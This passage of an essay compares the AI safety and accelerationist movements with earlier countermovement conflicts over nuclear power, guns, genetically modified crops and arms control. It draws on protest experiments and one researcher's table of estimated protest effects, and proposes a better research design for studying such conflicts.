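Both sides can even cite the same case, Germany's nuclear phase-out. German energy companies stood to make about €73 billion in extra profit from a 2010 law that let reactors run longer. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, huge protests broke out, the Green party threatened the government in state elections, and Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed course. Germany completed the phase-out in April 2023, despite high energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The two sides can agree on these events and still disagree about whether the decision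 was wise. An accelerationist can say Germany was frightened into giving up clean power, while a pause advocate can say the case proves that the public can defeat a profitable industry.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a much broader comparison in his book *The Coming Wave*. He groups AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, and concludes that attempts to contain them fail in the long run. But some of the attempts he counts as failures lasted so long that most safety advocates would be delighted with a delay half as long. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most foreign influence for almost 300 years.

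### Unequal opponents

Meyer himself later helped to challenge the assumption that opposing movements are roughly alike. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, which he wrote with Eulalie Laschever, linked the gun-rights side's longer growth to its steadier revenue. The study drew on news reports, government records, polls and data on organisations from 1945 to 2015. Gun-rights groups raised nearly $285 million more than gun-control groups in 2012, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Decades-old gun control debate reshaped by new advocacy groups*.

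The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since a growing group also attracts more money. But steady income plausibly matters in its own right, because a group that can pay its staff in a quiet year doesn't have to rebuild before the next fight. Neither side in the AI contest has that security, because both rely on a few large donors.

Baumgartner and colleagues found more balance between opposing sides in the 98 lobbying issues they studied. Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* reports that advocates on both sides tended to form mixed coalitions, which roughly equalised their resources. This doesn't have to contradict the gun study, because a company, a union and a charity may work together on one bill and then separate, whereas a movement has to support itself between bills. The two AI camps could therefore look evenly matched in a fight over the FRONTIER Act, and one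 could still outlast the other.

### Does a large counterprotest bring people out?

If each side's activity draws people to its opponent, news of a large rival demonstration might lead more people to protest. Experimenters tested this in Germany before two demonstrations by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in May 2018 and in Erfurt in May 2019. Left-wing groups organised a counterprotest each time.

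The experimenters used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters from both sides. They gave each person a turnout forecast for each demonstration, choosing at random between a high and a low figure that experts had supplied. In Berlin, the figures were 10,000 and 5,000. They then asked how likely each person was to attend.

People on the left who saw the high forecast for their own side were 5.8 percentage points more likely to say they would go, while people on the right who saw the high forecast for theirs were 6.1 points less likely. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group.

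The experimenters think social reasons explain the difference. The left-wing protesters knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to find protests fun, which makes sense given that Berlin's nightclubs had organised a procession with electronic music. They could also expect more approval, since 43% of people in a national survey said they would praise the counterprotesters and only 20% said they would praise the AfD's marchers. These explanations are more tentative than the main result because the experimenters had not planned them in advance.

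Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than behavior. The experimenters asked participants to send photographs of themselves at the demonstrations, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The Berlin photographs showed an effect in the same direction as the survey answers, but it was statistically significant only on the left.

This is evidence against a simple version of mutual mobilisation, in which activists turn out because their rivals have. It does not test the more important version, in which activists turn out because their rivals seem about to win a law or a court case, as abortion-rights supporters did after Webster. A protester who learns that 10,000 opponents will march instead of 5,000 has not learned that such a win is near. The AI safety movement may therefore gain few marchers from accelerationist rallies, if any take place, but could still gain many from a federal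 ban on state AI laws.

### Estimating what protest achieved

A researcher who had joined AI protests reviewed attempts to restrain six technologies, several of them outside the United States. For each decision, the researcher estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability that it would happen.

| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
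| Cancelling Harvard's sunlight experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancelling SPICE, another sunlight experiment, 2012 | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer), 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
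| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These numbers are one person's judgement after two to four hours of reading on each case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. The original calculation also exaggerated the effect of protest by subtracting the chance of success without it from 100%, as if protest had made success certain. The researcher changed the definition after a reader pointed this out. Even after decades of archival research, historians still disagree about how much the freeze campaign influenced Reagan, so a range of 20 to 40 points is best read as a guess.

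The researcher also looked for technologies where protest might have made a difference, so the table can't show how often protest works. Another reader objected that none of the cases involved an industry with as much money at stake as AI, or one that governments considered as important to national competition. The researcher pointed to the German reactors and to Reagan's security advisers, who opposed arms control, but agreed that AI might be more strategically important than any of the cases.

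The review is more useful for the cases it adds. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Europeans turned against genetically modified crops even though the crops had caused no disaster. Campaigners had been organising since the 1980s, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease were enough to alarm the public about food and biotechnology. The AI safety movement may also be able to win public support without an AI catastrophe.

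The estimates are less encouraging for advocates of an international pause, because the researcher gave protest little credit for treaties, even where it seemed to have influenced a national government.

### What a better test would need

A better test would begin with a list of conflicts chosen before anyone knew how they would end. Baumgartner and colleagues built such a list, as they explain on the website Good Authority. They picked lobbyists at random from reports filed with the Senate and asked each one which issue they were spending the most time on that week. This brought in dull issues that a historian would probably not have chosen. They then interviewed lobbyists on the other sides of each issue and followed it for four years.

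Their method would need two changes to test countermovement theory. Four years of follow-up is too short, since a study of the abortion conflict that ended in 1977 would have missed most of it. And a sample that starts with lobbyists leaves out campaigns too poor to hire one. Researchers could instead collect every proposal to restrict a technology that appeared in 1975 in, say, the state legislatures and national newspapers of several countries, choose 100 at random, and trace each to the present. If 20 had ended in stalemate, the margin of error on that share would be about eight percentage points, far narrower than four cases allow.

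Before they started, the researchers would have to write down how many people or groups make a movement, how many years without either side winning make a stalemate, and whether to judge the result after 10, 20 or 40 years. One team could then record the features each conflict had at its start, such as party division and sources of income, without knowing how it ended, while another team recorded the endings. At least two people should code each case independently and publish how often they disagreed. The sample should also include campaigns that met no organised opposition, because only a comparison with them can show whether a countermovement makes deadlock more likely.

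Researchers could start a similar study of AI now. They could draw a random sample of the AI bills that state legislators introduce in 2027, record who supports and opposes each one, and publish their predictions before the votes. Within two or three years, the study could show whether organised opposition, party division or money best predicts which bills fail, but it would not show whether the AI contest will last for decades.
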